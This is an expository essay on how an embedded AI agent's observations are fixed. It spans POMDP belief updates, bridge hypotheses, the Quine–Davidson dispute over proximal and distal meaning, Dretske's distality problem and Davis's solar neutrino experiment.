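# How an embedded AI agent determines which events count as its observations

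## What it means to ask which events are an agent's observations

In the theory of learning and decision, an observation is an event or datum that an agent uses to update its beliefs or select its actions. Most of the theory assumes that the agent receives a stream of symbols and only has to work out what to do with it. But an embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, is smaller than it, and can be changed or destroyed by it. Its observations are therefore physical events like any others, and something has to determine which ones they are. This problem comes up in epistemology, the philosophy of science, physics and research on artificial agents, and the answers differ a good deal.

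Suppose a robot has to find out whether a lamp is on. When the lamp lights, photons cross the room and pass through a lens, charge builds up on a chip, a converter turns the charge into numbers, and the numbers enter a memory buffer. A program then reads the buffer and raises the probability it assigns to "the lamp is on". Each event in this chain could arguably count as the observation. In ordinary speech, we can say that the robot observed the lamp, the light, a pattern of charge, or the number 250. Philosophers call the events close to the agent proximal and the remote ones distal. The charge on the chip is proximal compared with the lamp but distal compared with the buffer.

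The choice starts to matter when something goes wrong. Suppose the lamp is off and the program concludes that it is on. Perhaps a pixel has stuck at full brightness, or someone is shining a torch into the lens, or an intruder has written a high number into the buffer. If the observation is the lamp's lighting, the robot observed nothing in any of these cases; it was in a state that it could not tell apart from observing. If the observation is the number in the buffer, the robot observed correctly every time, because the number really was high, and the whole mistake lies in the inference from number to lamp. A stuck pixel is then no failure of observation at all. It is one more fact about the surroundings, which a better model would have allowed for. With the observation placed at the charge on the chip, the torch produces a true observation that misleads, while the intruder falsifies the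 record of one. (The stuck pixel is awkward here: it depends on whether any charge will do or only charge that light produced.)

The choice of which event counts as the observation affects which mistakes an agent can discover. In the textbook form of Bayesian updating, a learner gives its observation probability one and revises everything else around it. A robot that conditions on "the lamp is on" can therefore never find out that the pixel had stuck, as it could if it had conditioned on "the buffer holds 250" instead.

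### The loop that assumes an answer

In the standard model, an agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines the interface between them as two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations. An agent is a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and an environment is a function from histories to probabilities over observations. The paper points out that these definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which side of the interface is observing, let alone which physical part, such as a lens or a buffer, receives the observations. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists the clear separation of agent from environment as the model's first strong assumption.

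For agents that cannot see the full state of their world, the usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function, a finite set of observations and an observation function O. The value O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent makes observation o after it takes action a and lands in state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and updates it by

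b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Their small example has four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can receive two observations, one on the goal square and another everywhere else. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that hits a wall stays put. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief across the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east with the same result, it is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned a lot about its position from not seeing the goal. The calculation is exact, but it requires "no goal here" to be on the list of observations already, and the definition does not specify which physical event counts as that observation.

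Kaelbling and colleagues motivate the theory with a robot that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner in an office building. Two modellers can represent this robot as different decision processes, depending on what they list as its observations. If one lists "corner", O records the misperception as the probability that a corridor yields "corner". If the other lists raw camera images, the list is enormous and O describes optics. Getting from an image to "corner" is then part of the agent's own reasoning, so the mistake is a bad inference rather than a misperception.

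Textbooks define an agent's observations loosely. *Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, divides an agent into a body and a controller. Input arrives at both, since stimuli reach the body and its sensors convert them into percepts for the controller. The percepts may be arrays of pixels, but according to the book they are more often features such as lines, edges and depth, or specialised information such as which part of a display a student is looking at. That last percept is much closer to the distal event, out in the world, than to the stimulus at the sensor.

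### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what the loop leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no such function to give inputs to, she can't hold an accurate model of the whole environment in her head, and her decisions are part of the world she is modelling.

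Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The more common word is Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A Cartesian agent stands apart from its environment and is connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. The best-known formal example is AIXI, an idealised learner with an input channel given in advance. Demski and Garrabrant recognise an embedded agent by four marks: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of everything else. They describe these marks as entangled, and one of their examples concerns observation. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If the robot's program also runs in a second robot in another room, with another camera, "the number my program reads" no longer refers to a single buffer.

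A POMDP can model changes to an agent's own sensors, which might suggest that embeddedness needs no new formalism, but the modeller must first specify what the observation o is. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025) treats an agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's state. It considers environments that can alter the observation function itself, such as one where an agent must gather a resource to keep its eyesight sharp. A POMDP can represent this by including sharpness of sight in the state s′ and making O depend on it, and the same method handles the stuck pixel. But an agent that has to build the model from the inside doesn't have o specified for it.

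### Bridge rules and what they cost

Suppose Emmy had a complete physical theory of her world. It would list particles or fields and their values, but not "I see a light." To test the theory against her data, she needs a bridge rule, which translates states of the physical theory into observations. One such rule for the robot is that if the voltage in this memory cell is high, the datum is 1. Another, about a more distant cause, is that if the filament of that lamp is glowing, the datum is 1. Rob Bensinger, whose essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) introduced the term in this setting, calls the gap a type error because the hypotheses are about atoms, while the data are in whatever format the mind uses. He doubts that self-knowledge would close the gap. An AI might decode its visual field into bits and inspect its own transistors under a microscope, and still have to work out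 whether positive voltage corresponds to 1 or 0. An agent may treat its bridge rule as an uncertain belief that it can revise on evidence, and the rule is then called a bridge hypothesis.

Bridge rules are part of a larger task called naturalised induction, which Bensinger defines in *Naturalized Induction* as building a learner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. Much of the work on this task represents each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data. The hypothesis's description length is the number of bits in the shortest such program, and a simplicity prior gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). This formula comes from imagining a computer fed with coin flips, where the chance that the first ℓ flips spell out a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ).

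Suppose the robot's buffer reads 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Under one hypothesis, the lamp blinks, which takes 10 bits to state (all bit counts here are invented), and the bridge rule is that the buffer copies the lamp, which takes another 3. The total is 13 bits, for a weight of 1/8,192. Under a rival hypothesis, the lamp burns steadily, which takes 6 bits, and the bridge rule is that every second reading drops to zero, which takes 10. The total is 16 bits, for a weight of 1/65,536. Both hypotheses predict the readings perfectly, so more readings in the same pattern won't change their relative probability. The prior favors the blinking lamp by eight to one, which gives probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11 if these are the only candidates. The rival has simpler physics but loses because its bridge rule is longer. If the prior counted only the bits spent on physics, the steady lamp would win by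 sixteen to one. Description length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but with programs this short, that shift can reverse the result.

### Three questions about one lamp

Three questions about the robot are easy to confuse: which events cause its data, which events its data are evidence about, and which events are its data.

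The causes of the number in the buffer include the lamp, the switch, whoever pressed the switch, the power station and the grinding of the lens. Physics and the history of the room determine that these are all causes, regardless of anyone's choice. But nothing in the causal record singles out the lamp as the thing observed.

The number can be evidence about things that did not cause it. A high reading is evidence that the lamp next door, on the same circuit, has power, although that lamp did not help produce the reading. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives a stranger case, in which an agent that senses how much of its own memory is in use has evidence that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. The number can also have causes about which it provides almost no evidence, such as the person who ground the lens. What it is evidence for also depends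 on background beliefs, so two robots with the same number in their buffers may learn different things from it.

The same essay follows light from the retina through neural firings to the visual cortex and identifies the datum as the internal fact that the agent then uses to decide what sort of universe it is in. The sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), describes this in terms of two processes, one that produces updates and one that undergoes them. This criterion rules out the power station and, for our robot, the lamp, but it does not pick out a single event. A processor may copy the number from the buffer into a cache and from there into a register before the program compares it with anything, and every copy contributes to the update. Normally the copies agree, so it doesn't matter which one counts as the observation. But if a stray particle flips one bit in the cache,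 so that 250 becomes 122, the criterion does not settle which number the robot observed.

Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments. For example, the fact that the lamp caused the number does not show that the lamp is the robot's datum. And even if the datum is a number in a buffer, the robot may still have evidence about things outside the buffer.

### What could fix the answer

A theory fixes an agent's observations if two people who accept the theory and know all the facts it deals in must agree on which events are the observations. Ordinary physics does badly on this test because it describes every link in the lamp chain in the same terms, as a state that follows from an earlier state. To do better, it would need a special kind of interaction that counts as observing.

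The agent's program is a more promising basis for identifying its observations. The program specifies how it reads input, so anyone who knows the program and its execution knows what string it read. But we still have to determine which physical process is running the program and which code relates that process to the string. The code matters because the same voltages represent different strings depending on whether high voltage means 1 or 0.

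Statistical structure alone doesn't settle which events are observations, because more than one set of variables can carry all the influence of the outside on the inside. In a simple chain, every link does this. Once the charge on the chip is known, the lamp doesn't help predict the program's state, and once the contents of the buffer are known, the charge doesn't help either. The result also depends on which variables the model includes.

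Perhaps only someone's decision settles which events are an agent's observations. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nearly every agent admits many plausible boundaries between itself and its environment, and they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on the activity. Jiang (2019) had made a similar point about pre-processing steps in learning systems in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, which seems to me too strong a word for what their examples support.

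They leave open whether some principle, such as predictive power, could select among frames, and many boundaries can be plausible without being equally good. They describe their case as purely philosophical, with a formal definition of frames and a proof still to come. In any case, a designer's decision is limited by what the program does. If someone declares one memory address to be the robot's observation but the program reads a different address, the declaration is false.

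## Quine and Davidson: nerve endings or shared objects

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that natural science could settle which events count as a person's observations, and he placed them at the nerve endings. Donald Davidson, who agreed with much of Quine's philosophy, argued against this for years. He held that what people say and believe gets its content from things they share with others, such as rabbits, and that nerve endings are only part of the route by which rabbits affect us. The dispute is hard to follow partly because it concerns both the events from which a person learns about the world and the things that the person's sentences are about.

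### Settling for psychology

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, starts from the failure of empiricists to define talk of bodies in terms of sense experience and to justify beliefs about bodies on the same basis. The justification failed because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. Rudolf Carnap came nearest to carrying out the definitions, in 1928, but Quine argues that statements about bodies cannot be translated into statements about experience, because a typical one has no experiential consequences of its own. Only a sizeable block of theory has them, so a failed prediction shows that something in the block is false without showing what. Quine therefore sees no reason to invent an account of how science might rest on experience when psychologists could find out how people actually get from experience to science.

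Quine's naturalised epistemology treats the knower as a physical subject who receives a controlled input, such as patterns of light at various frequencies, and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. The investigator wants to know how so little input leads to so much output. Relying on optics and psychology would be circular if the aim were to justify science from the ground up, but Quine has given up that aim. He also accepts that investigators are in the same position as their subjects, because their own physics and psychology grew out of the same kind of stimulation.

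This change of aim lets Quine settle what counts as an observation, which his predecessors could not. Light falls on the retina in two dimensions, yet people see in three without conscious inference. The observation could be either the flat pattern, of which nobody is aware, or the scene in depth. Philosophers who wanted to justify their beliefs had to begin from what they were aware of, so they favoured the scene. Quine no longer needs the observer to be aware of the observation, so he counts the stimulation of the receptors as the observation. He asks which item is causally nearer to the receptors instead of which comes first in the order of knowledge.

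In his work of the 1990s, Quine defined a person's global stimulus as the set of all the sensory receptors triggered in that person over a short time. When a rabbit runs across a lawn, the watcher's global stimulus includes receptors in the eye that respond to the rabbit and the grass, and receptors in the ears and skin that respond to the wind. The related notion of stimulus meaning goes back to *Word and Object* (1960), though Quine only later settled on triggered receptors as the stimulations it refers to. *Observation Sentences Revisited* (Kemp 2022) gives the later definition, in which the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a person is an ordered pair: the range of stimulations that would prompt the person to assent to the sentence, and the range that would prompt dissent. For "Rabbit", the first range includes stimulations from the running rabbit and from a good stuffed one, and the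 second includes stimulation from an empty lawn.

An observation sentence is, roughly, one that people accept or reject because of what is stimulating them at the moment, such as "It's raining". "Interest rates are rising" is not an observation sentence, because assent to it hardly varies with present stimulation. "I've got butterflies" is also excluded, because nobody else can check it. Quine has trouble making this definition exact. If the verdict had to depend on present stimulation alone, no sentence would qualify, because a speaker must have learned the language first. He could exempt the information needed to understand the sentence, but this requires a distinction between the sentence's meaning and other beliefs that everyone shares, and he denies that there is one. He therefore defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict under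 the same stimulation.

The width of the community then affects the result. A physicist looks at some apparatus and sees an X-ray tube, while a beginner sees glass, metal and wires. Norwood Russell Hanson had concluded from such cases that observation cannot be an impartial source of evidence. Quine replies that "That's an X-ray tube" may be an observation sentence among specialists and not among English speakers at large. (Physicists who say that they observe the core of the sun, as in the case that Dudley Shapere made famous, would need a very narrow community indeed.)

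By this point, Quine holds that a person's evidence consists of events at the receptors, but that the sentences stating it are usually about bodies, since speakers agree most easily about bodies.

### No two people share receptors

The definition refers to the same stimulation in different speakers, but a stimulation is a set of triggered receptors, and no two people share receptors. Requiring corresponding receptors instead doesn't help, because the layout of the nerves differs from one body to the next. Strictly, then, "Rabbit" never has the same stimulus meaning for two people, although it is supposed to be a sentence on which they can check each other's theories. Quine saw the problem himself. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, quotes a 1965 essay in which Quine calls it absurd to suppose that different people's receptors match, and adds that it ought not to matter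 anyway whether they do.

Quine took about thirty years to explain why it doesn't matter whether different people's stimulations are alike. In 1981 he defined observation sentences for one speaker at a time. A sentence is observational for a speaker if the speaker gives the same verdict whenever the same total set of receptors fires, and it is observational for a community if it is observational for each member. According to Kemp, Lars Bergström objected at a 1988 conference that a sentence could pass this test for two speakers who assent to it in different situations. If one person said "Gavagai" whenever it rained and another whenever the sun shone, each would be consistent. Quine therefore added that the speakers must agree when they witness the occasion together. We judge whether someone is witnessing the occasion by imagining ourselves in that person's position. Quine now thought that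 a theory of language could do without likeness of stimulation.

The agreement still needed an explanation. A rabbit appears, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai", and a translator guesses that this means "Rabbit". When they later see another rabbit, the translator tries "Gavagai" and the speaker approves. Each of them found the two scenes alike, which leaves the question of why their standards of likeness match if their receptors don't.

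Quine's final answer, published in 1996, is a pre-established harmony of standards of perceptual similarity. The phrase "pre-established harmony" comes from Leibniz, who held that God had arranged for separate minds to stay coordinated without interacting. Perceptual similarity in Quine's sense concerns a single person, and an experimenter can test for it without comparing that person's nerves with anyone else's. In the procedure, which Vilardo quotes, the experimenter rewards a movement that the subject happens to make while receiving one stimulation, then penalizes the same movement when the subject makes it under a second, somewhat similar stimulation. The experimenter then presents a third stimulation, intermediate between the other two in the receptors it triggers. If the subject makes the movement again despite the recent penalty, the third stimulation was perceptually more similar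 to the first than to the second.

Natural selection explains the harmony. Animals expect similar stimulations to have similar sequels, and those whose standards of similarity fitted the regularities of their surroundings were better at catching prey and escaping predators. People inherit their standards from common ancestors, so their standards agree with one another as well as with the environment.

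This is a plausible account of why people tend to agree, though Quine only sketches it and gives no detailed evolutionary evidence. It is less clear what the agreement consists in. Kemp suggests that Quine's final view could be read as making agreement merely apparent, since each speaker responds to his own stimulations and evolution ensures that the responses coincide. In Quine's explanation, two people's standards match because both fit a world of rabbits and predators. This reliance on the environment brings him closer to Davidson than his talk of receptors suggests.

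### Davidson's warthog

Davidson presented his main attack, "Meaning, Truth and Evidence", at the same conference in 1988 and published it in 1990. He describes a causal chain that begins with something like a rabbit scurrying by, passes through the nervous system and ends in a belief. He asks where along this chain the belief gets its content. On the proximal theory, which he attributes to Quine, two speakers' observation sentences have the same meaning if the same patterns of stimulation prompt assent to them and dissent from them. On Davidson's own distal theory, they have the same meaning if the same objects and events prompt assent and dissent.

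*Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning* (Greimann 2005) quotes and reconstructs Davidson's argument. Suppose a warthog gives a man the same sensory stimulations that a rabbit gives his interpreter. When a warthog trots by, the man says "Gavagai!" An interpreter who goes by stimulus meaning has to translate this as "Lo, a rabbit", which is correct under the proximal theory. But there is no rabbit, so the man is wrong, and he will be wrong every time. Davidson thinks the supposition is quite ordinary. He gives astigmatism and deafness as mild examples, then considers Martians who find their way by sonar and brains in vats that receive whatever stimulations a mad scientist chooses. If all of a person's senses are rearranged in this way, most of that person's beliefs about their surroundings are false, even when the interpreter has made no mistake by the theory's standard.

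The man can also interpret his interpreter by the same method and find him just as badly mistaken. Neither has reason to think that his own senses are the ones that get the world right. Davidson concludes that a theory of content leads to scepticism if it puts stimulations between the world and our picture of it. If content instead depends on the objects that prompt assent, the interpreter must translate "Gavagai!" as "Lo, a warthog", and what the man said is true.

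Davidson's positive proposal is usually called triangulation. Two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and the common cause of their responses determines the content of what they say.

In the warthog argument, Davidson assumes that two people can receive the same stimulations, which Quine by then denied. Bergström argues in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that the argument therefore misses its target. Davidson had anticipated this reply. If different patterns of stimulation can give a sentence the same meaning for different people, he says, we can match one speaker's patterns with another's only by looking at what causes both, which is a distal theory in disguise. Bergström answers that we can instead match the sentences by checking whether the two speakers tend to assent on the same occasions, without mentioning receptors or external objects such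 as rabbits, and that each speaker's use of a sentence still depends on the stimulations he receives. This seems right for the individual speaker, but an occasion common to two speakers is a circumstance outside both of them, so Davidson's point about comparing speakers still stands.

### Does the shared cause pick out one link?

The two speakers' receptors lie on separate causal chains that meet at the rabbit when traced backwards, which explains why triangulation seems to locate content there. But causal chains don't begin with the distal stimulus, as Bergström observes. The dog that flushed out the rabbit and the rabbit's parents are also common causes of both speakers' words. Choosing the rabbit because the sentence is about rabbits would require knowing what the sentence is about before identifying its cause, so the cause could not explain what the sentence is about.

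He suggests a better definition on Davidson's behalf: the distal stimulus is the closest event in the chain that is publicly observable and salient in the situation. Closeness alone wouldn't be enough, because the closest common cause might be the rabbit's near flank or the light scattered from it. The definition therefore depends mainly on salience, and Davidson says that what is salient for speakers and their interpreters narrows down the relevant cause. But Vilardo reports that, for Davidson, salience is a matter of similar responses. People pick out the rabbit because they respond in similar ways to its front, its back, and the sight of it running or sitting still. So facts about the observers, together with the causal chain, determine which link they share, and Quine's pre-established harmony is meant to explain those facts.

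The same dependence appears when we ask how a sentence keeps its meaning from one day to the next. Yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, so if the same meaning requires the same cause, "It's raining" means something new each time. Davidson could say that the causes need only be of the same kind. Bergström objects that we then need to know which events are of the same kind, and if the test is that people react to them with the same words, verbal habits determine meaning after all. He also considers someone who sees water falling outside the window and says "It's raining" when a neighbour is watering the lawn. The watering is the cause on this occasion, but the sentence hasn't come to mean that someone is watering the lawn. Davidson can fairly reply that meaning depends on the usual cause, but identifying the usual cause again requires a way of sorting causes into kinds.

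Two further cases support opposite conclusions. In Bergström's case, a person learns to use "That's red" in the normal way, and then something, perhaps a pair of spectacles, makes green things produce in him the stimulations that red things used to produce. He now calls green things red. It is natural to say that his words mean what they always did and that he has the colours wrong, which is the proximal verdict. *The Davidson–Quine Dispute on Meaning and Knowledge* (Marvan 2007) takes the other case from Davidson. A person in goggles that reverse the visual field receives stimulations quite unlike everyone else's, but after a period of adjustment she talks to people without difficulty, so her words apparently still mean what they did before.

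A plausible way to reconcile the two is to look at training. The man with the spectacles still responds as he learned to before he put them on, while the woman with the goggles has learned new responses. On this view, meaning depends on the connection that learning has established between stimulation and object, not on the present stimulation or the present object alone. Bergström thinks the proximal verdict is at least as good in such cases, but adds, in Quine's spirit, that the two theories may not disagree about any real fact.

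### What the stimulations were for

According to Kemp, Quine had three reasons for not starting from shared objects such as rabbits, as Davidson did. Some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no conspicuous object. Such a sentence could be taken to be about a situation, but Quine found situations vague and too close to facts and propositions, which he did not believe in. His most important reason was that he wanted to explain how creatures who start with nothing but stimulations come to speak of enduring objects. A theory that begins with a shared rabbit presupposes this ability. At the stage Quine has in mind, a child's "Rabbit" is a response to a whole pattern of stimulation, somewhat like a bird's call, and doesn't yet refer to anything. Reference comes later, with pronouns, plurals and ways of telling whether this is the same rabbit as before.

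Quine also denied that the dispute over meaning was as deep as Davidson thought. In 1993 he wrote that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's. Marvan accepts this and argues that, for Quine, stimulations never fixed the content of sentences. On his reading, they belonged to the scientific observer's explanation of why communication works, and Quine chose them for convenience, because brain states are too complicated and experiences too hard to describe. Marvan quotes a remark from the same year, "interface is an artifice". In 1969 the location of observation had looked like something that science could settle. If the remark means what it seems to, theorists choose the location to make their theory clear, and could have chosen another.

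Davidson also objects that the firing of a nerve is an event, and that only a belief can give a reason for another belief. A stimulation may cause someone to believe that it is raining without being evidence for that belief. Bergström defends Quine with his own principle that a competent speaker is justified, other things being equal, in assenting to an observation sentence when the stimulation he receives belongs to its affirmative stimulus meaning. In one of his two examples, somebody remotely controls a man's nerve endings and gives him the stimulation that rain would give. The man mistakenly believes that it is raining, but he has made no error of judgement. In the other, interference deeper in the nervous system produces the same belief without the stimulation. Bergström holds that this belief is unjustified because the man has temporarily lost his competence with the sentence.

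This pair of cases gives the receptors a function, which is to separate deception by the world from malfunction in the person. But the verdict on the second case is open to doubt, because the man can't tell the two kinds of interference apart, and anyone who thinks justification depends on how things seem to him will treat them alike.

Greimann defends Quine against the charge of scepticism but rejects the theory for another reason. He argues that Davidson combines a proximal account of meaning with a distal account of truth. If stimulations fix meaning, they should fix truth as well, and "Lo, a rabbit" is true when the speaker's stimulations belong to its affirmative stimulus meaning. In that case the man who sees a warthog speaks truly, as does the brain in the vat, and there is no massive error. But this leads to what Greimann calls semantic solipsism. Gottlob Frege had objected that if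 "the Moon" stood for an idea in each speaker's mind, two people who disagreed about the Moon would be talking about different things and could both be right. Greimann finds the same defect here, because the truth of what each speaker says would depend on that speaker's own stimulations.

The objection is strong against anyone who holds the theory in this pure form, but it is doubtful that Quine did. Greimann himself cites a 1970 passage in which Quine says that reality makes sentences true. In a reply that Bergström quotes, Quine gives up empiricism as a theory of truth and keeps it only as a theory of evidence. If truth and evidence are separate, the man in Davidson's example can have excellent evidence for something false. This is an ordinary situation, though Davidson would say that a theory of meaning should not allow it to become the general case.

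Vilardo finds both views in *Word and Object*. In the preface, Quine calls language a social art and ties linguistic meaning to responses to socially observable stimulations. In the second chapter, however, he insists that the translator must match stimulations, not animals, because a counterfeit rabbit could produce the same stimulation as a real one. Vilardo suggests that the dispute with Davidson was one of the main reasons Quine later revised his account, and Quine said in 1990 that their conversations had moved him to an intermediate position. The dates only partly support her, because Quine had noticed the trouble with unshared receptors by 1965, long before Davidson's paper. Kemp also partly credits the last formulation to an exchange with Gary Ebbs.

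### A centimetre outside the skin

In *Word and Object*, Quine wrote ambiguously of the pattern of light striking the eye, and only later made clear that he meant the response of the nerves. Kemp proposes using the light instead. His "stimulus field" consists of the physical forces and airborne chemicals present over a short time in a layer about a centimetre thick around the body. If the observer's body were removed and everything just outside its surface stayed as it was, another person could occupy the same gap and receive the same light, but could not have the first observer's retina.

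He builds the stimulus field for a sentence from entries with four parts: the sentence put to the subject, a location at the body, the force found there, and the subject's verdict. One entry reads "Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide, yes. For hearing, microphones at the ears record the sound. For vision, he imagines a pinhole camera between the eyes that takes in 180 degrees horizontally and 120 vertically, at wavelengths from 380 to 740 nanometres. He collects such entries for many speakers, and those that hold for, say, 95 per cent of them make up the sentence's stimulus field for the community.

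The proposal handles the earlier examples rather well. The layer around Davidson's unusual man contains light from a warthog, so his "Gavagai!" pairs with the interpreter's "warthog", as Davidson wanted. A perfect counterfeit of a rabbit sends out the same light as a rabbit, so assent to "Rabbit" in front of it is a proper response to the field, as Quine wanted. Kemp (2024), in *Quine, evidence, and our science*, adds that the proposal lets investigators literally share their evidence. Dagfinn Føllesdal had made a similar suggestion to Quine in 1986, involving photographic plates at the observer's position, but Quine rejected it as figurative and limited to vision.

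Touch is harder to fit into Kemp's scheme. Air at one temperature may feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, so he prefers comparisons such as "x is warmer than y". In his entry for "Solid?", the subject grips an object, such as a baseball, and says yes. But a proximal account was supposed to leave out objects like the baseball, and Kemp concedes that the distinction between proximate and distal doesn't obviously apply to touch. Attention is also a problem, because someone may be watching a small event far away while a neighbour's protest sign fills most of the view, and the camera then records mainly the sign. Kemp expects repeated trials to expose such cases as noise.

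People's responses also determine what belongs to the field. X-rays and magnetic forces pass through the layer too, but they are excluded because nobody's verdicts vary with them. The field's contents are public, but an investigator who knew all the physics of the layer and nothing about the speakers could not tell which part of it was evidence for them.

### The distality problem

A version of the difficulty arises for a single creature without language. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske set out to explain the content of mental states by the information they carry. By his definition, a state r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is one given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than one given k alone.

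Suppose that a certain state occurs in a bird's brain only when a particular shape falls on its retina, and that only hawks cast this shape in the bird's surroundings. Given the state, the shape and the hawk each have probability one, so in this sense the state carries information about both. If A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A also carries the information that C. Every reliable link between the hawk and the brain therefore qualifies as something the state is about. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the hawk and not the shape on the retina.

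"Misrepresentation" (Dretske 1986) proposes a solution that relies on creatures with more than one way of detecting the same thing. Suppose the bird also enters the state when it hears a hawk's cry. Given the state, the hawk still has probability one, but neither the shape nor the sound does, because the bird may have seen the hawk without hearing it or heard it without seeing it. One objection is that "shape or sound" also has probability one, so the state might represent this disjunction of stimuli near the bird's body instead of the hawk. Dretske answers that a creature capable of learning keeps acquiring new signs, such as the alarm calls of other birds, so no fixed list of nearby stimuli stays correlated with the state over the creature's life, whereas hawks do.

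The answer works only for creatures that learn, and at any given moment some list still fits. It also doesn't rule out causes further back than the hawk. Every hawk hatched from an egg, so the state carries the information that an egg hatched. Dretske's book handles these earlier causes with a separate condition. The state carries information about the egg only because hawks come from eggs, while its information about the hawk doesn't depend on where hawks come from.

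## Solar neutrinos and thermometers: when an instrument's output counts as an observation

Astrophysicists say that they can observe the centre of the sun directly, although nobody has ever seen it. They mean that they can detect neutrinos, particles that are produced by fusion in the core and pass through the rest of the sun almost unimpeded. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), the American philosopher Dudley Shapere defended this usage. He thought that philosophers had confused observation with perception, and that scientists become able to observe more as they learn more about nature. Quine had placed observations at a person's nerve endings, but Shapere thought the receptor could be outside the body, like the tank of dry-cleaning fluid deep in a gold mine that was his main example.

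### From the solar core to a counter in South Dakota

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Raymond Davis (2003) describes how he came to build the detector. A neutrino leaves the sun about two seconds after its creation and reaches the Earth some eight minutes later. About 100 billion neutrinos cross each square centimetre of the Earth every second, but a human body captures only one about every seventy years, so Davis needed a very large target. In the mid-1960s, Brookhaven National Laboratory installed a tank for 378,000 litres of perchloroethylene, a liquid rich in chlorine, in the Homestake mine in South Dakota. The tank was almost 1,500 metres down, where the rock kept out most cosmic rays.

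Many physical steps connect the sun's core to the data. Most solar neutrinos carry too little energy to affect the tank. Those that do affect it come mainly from the decay of boron-8, a product of a rare side branch of the fusion process. Occasionally such a neutrino turns a chlorine-37 nucleus into radioactive argon-37. Every two or three months, Davis and his colleagues bubbled helium through the liquid for about twenty hours to carry off some 95 per cent of the argon, which they caught in a cold charcoal trap. They then sealed the argon in a counter with a volume of half a cubic centimetre or less. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days. When an atom decays, it releases electrons of a characteristic energy, which make the counter produce an electrical pulse.

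Gamma rays produce pulses too, and in the first two runs the argon samples gave no more counts than the background. But an argon decay's pulse rises faster than a gamma ray's, so from 1970 Davis used electronics that recorded how fast each pulse rose as well as how large it was. After about a year, a clear signal appeared.

He stated the result in solar neutrino units. One unit is 10⁻³⁶ captures per target atom per second, and the tank held about 2.1 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37. The average over 25 years was 2.56 units, so the number of argon atoms produced per day was

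2.56 × 10⁻³⁶ × 2.1 × 10³⁰ × 86,400 ≈ 0.46,

or roughly one atom every two days in a tank of 378,000 litres. The standard model of the sun predicts 7.6 units, which is about 1.4 atoms a day. Many physicists suspected the experiment. In one of several checks, 500 atoms of argon-37 went into the tank without Davis knowing the number, and he recovered them.

### Shapere's two conditions

*The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* (Ahmed, 2025) quotes Shapere's full definition, under which something is directly observed if an appropriate receptor receives information and that information travels to it from the thing itself without interference. Neutrinos from the sun's core seemed to meet both conditions. Light from the core does not, because matter on the way absorbs and scatters it so often that its energy takes about ten million years to reach the surface.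 Astronomers using a telescope therefore observe the surface and have to infer the state of the core with a model of the layers in between.

Applying either condition requires physics. Nobody could tell by looking at a tank of perchloroethylene that it was an appropriate receptor for anything, and for a time physicists did not know exactly what it was a receptor for. In the 1950s, Davis placed smaller tanks of a similar liquid beside nuclear reactors, which emit antineutrinos. It was unclear then whether neutrinos and antineutrinos were different particles. If they were the same, he should have found some captures, but he found none. He learned from this that chlorine is not a receptor for antineutrinos.

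On Shapere's view, scientists may rely on background theory when they observe, as long as the theory is not in question. A philosopher might object that relying on so much physics makes the whole procedure an inference. Shapere replied that the objector is using "inference" in the logical sense, in which any calculation counts. In the sense that matters for knowledge, he held, a conclusion is inferential only if there is a specific reason to doubt it.

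Most philosophers of science now accept that observation depends on theory in some such way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes a thermometer reading as evidence of a patient's temperature. The nurse is relying on claims about how the thermometer behaves. If those claims are false, the reading is not good evidence, even if the nurse has never thought about them.

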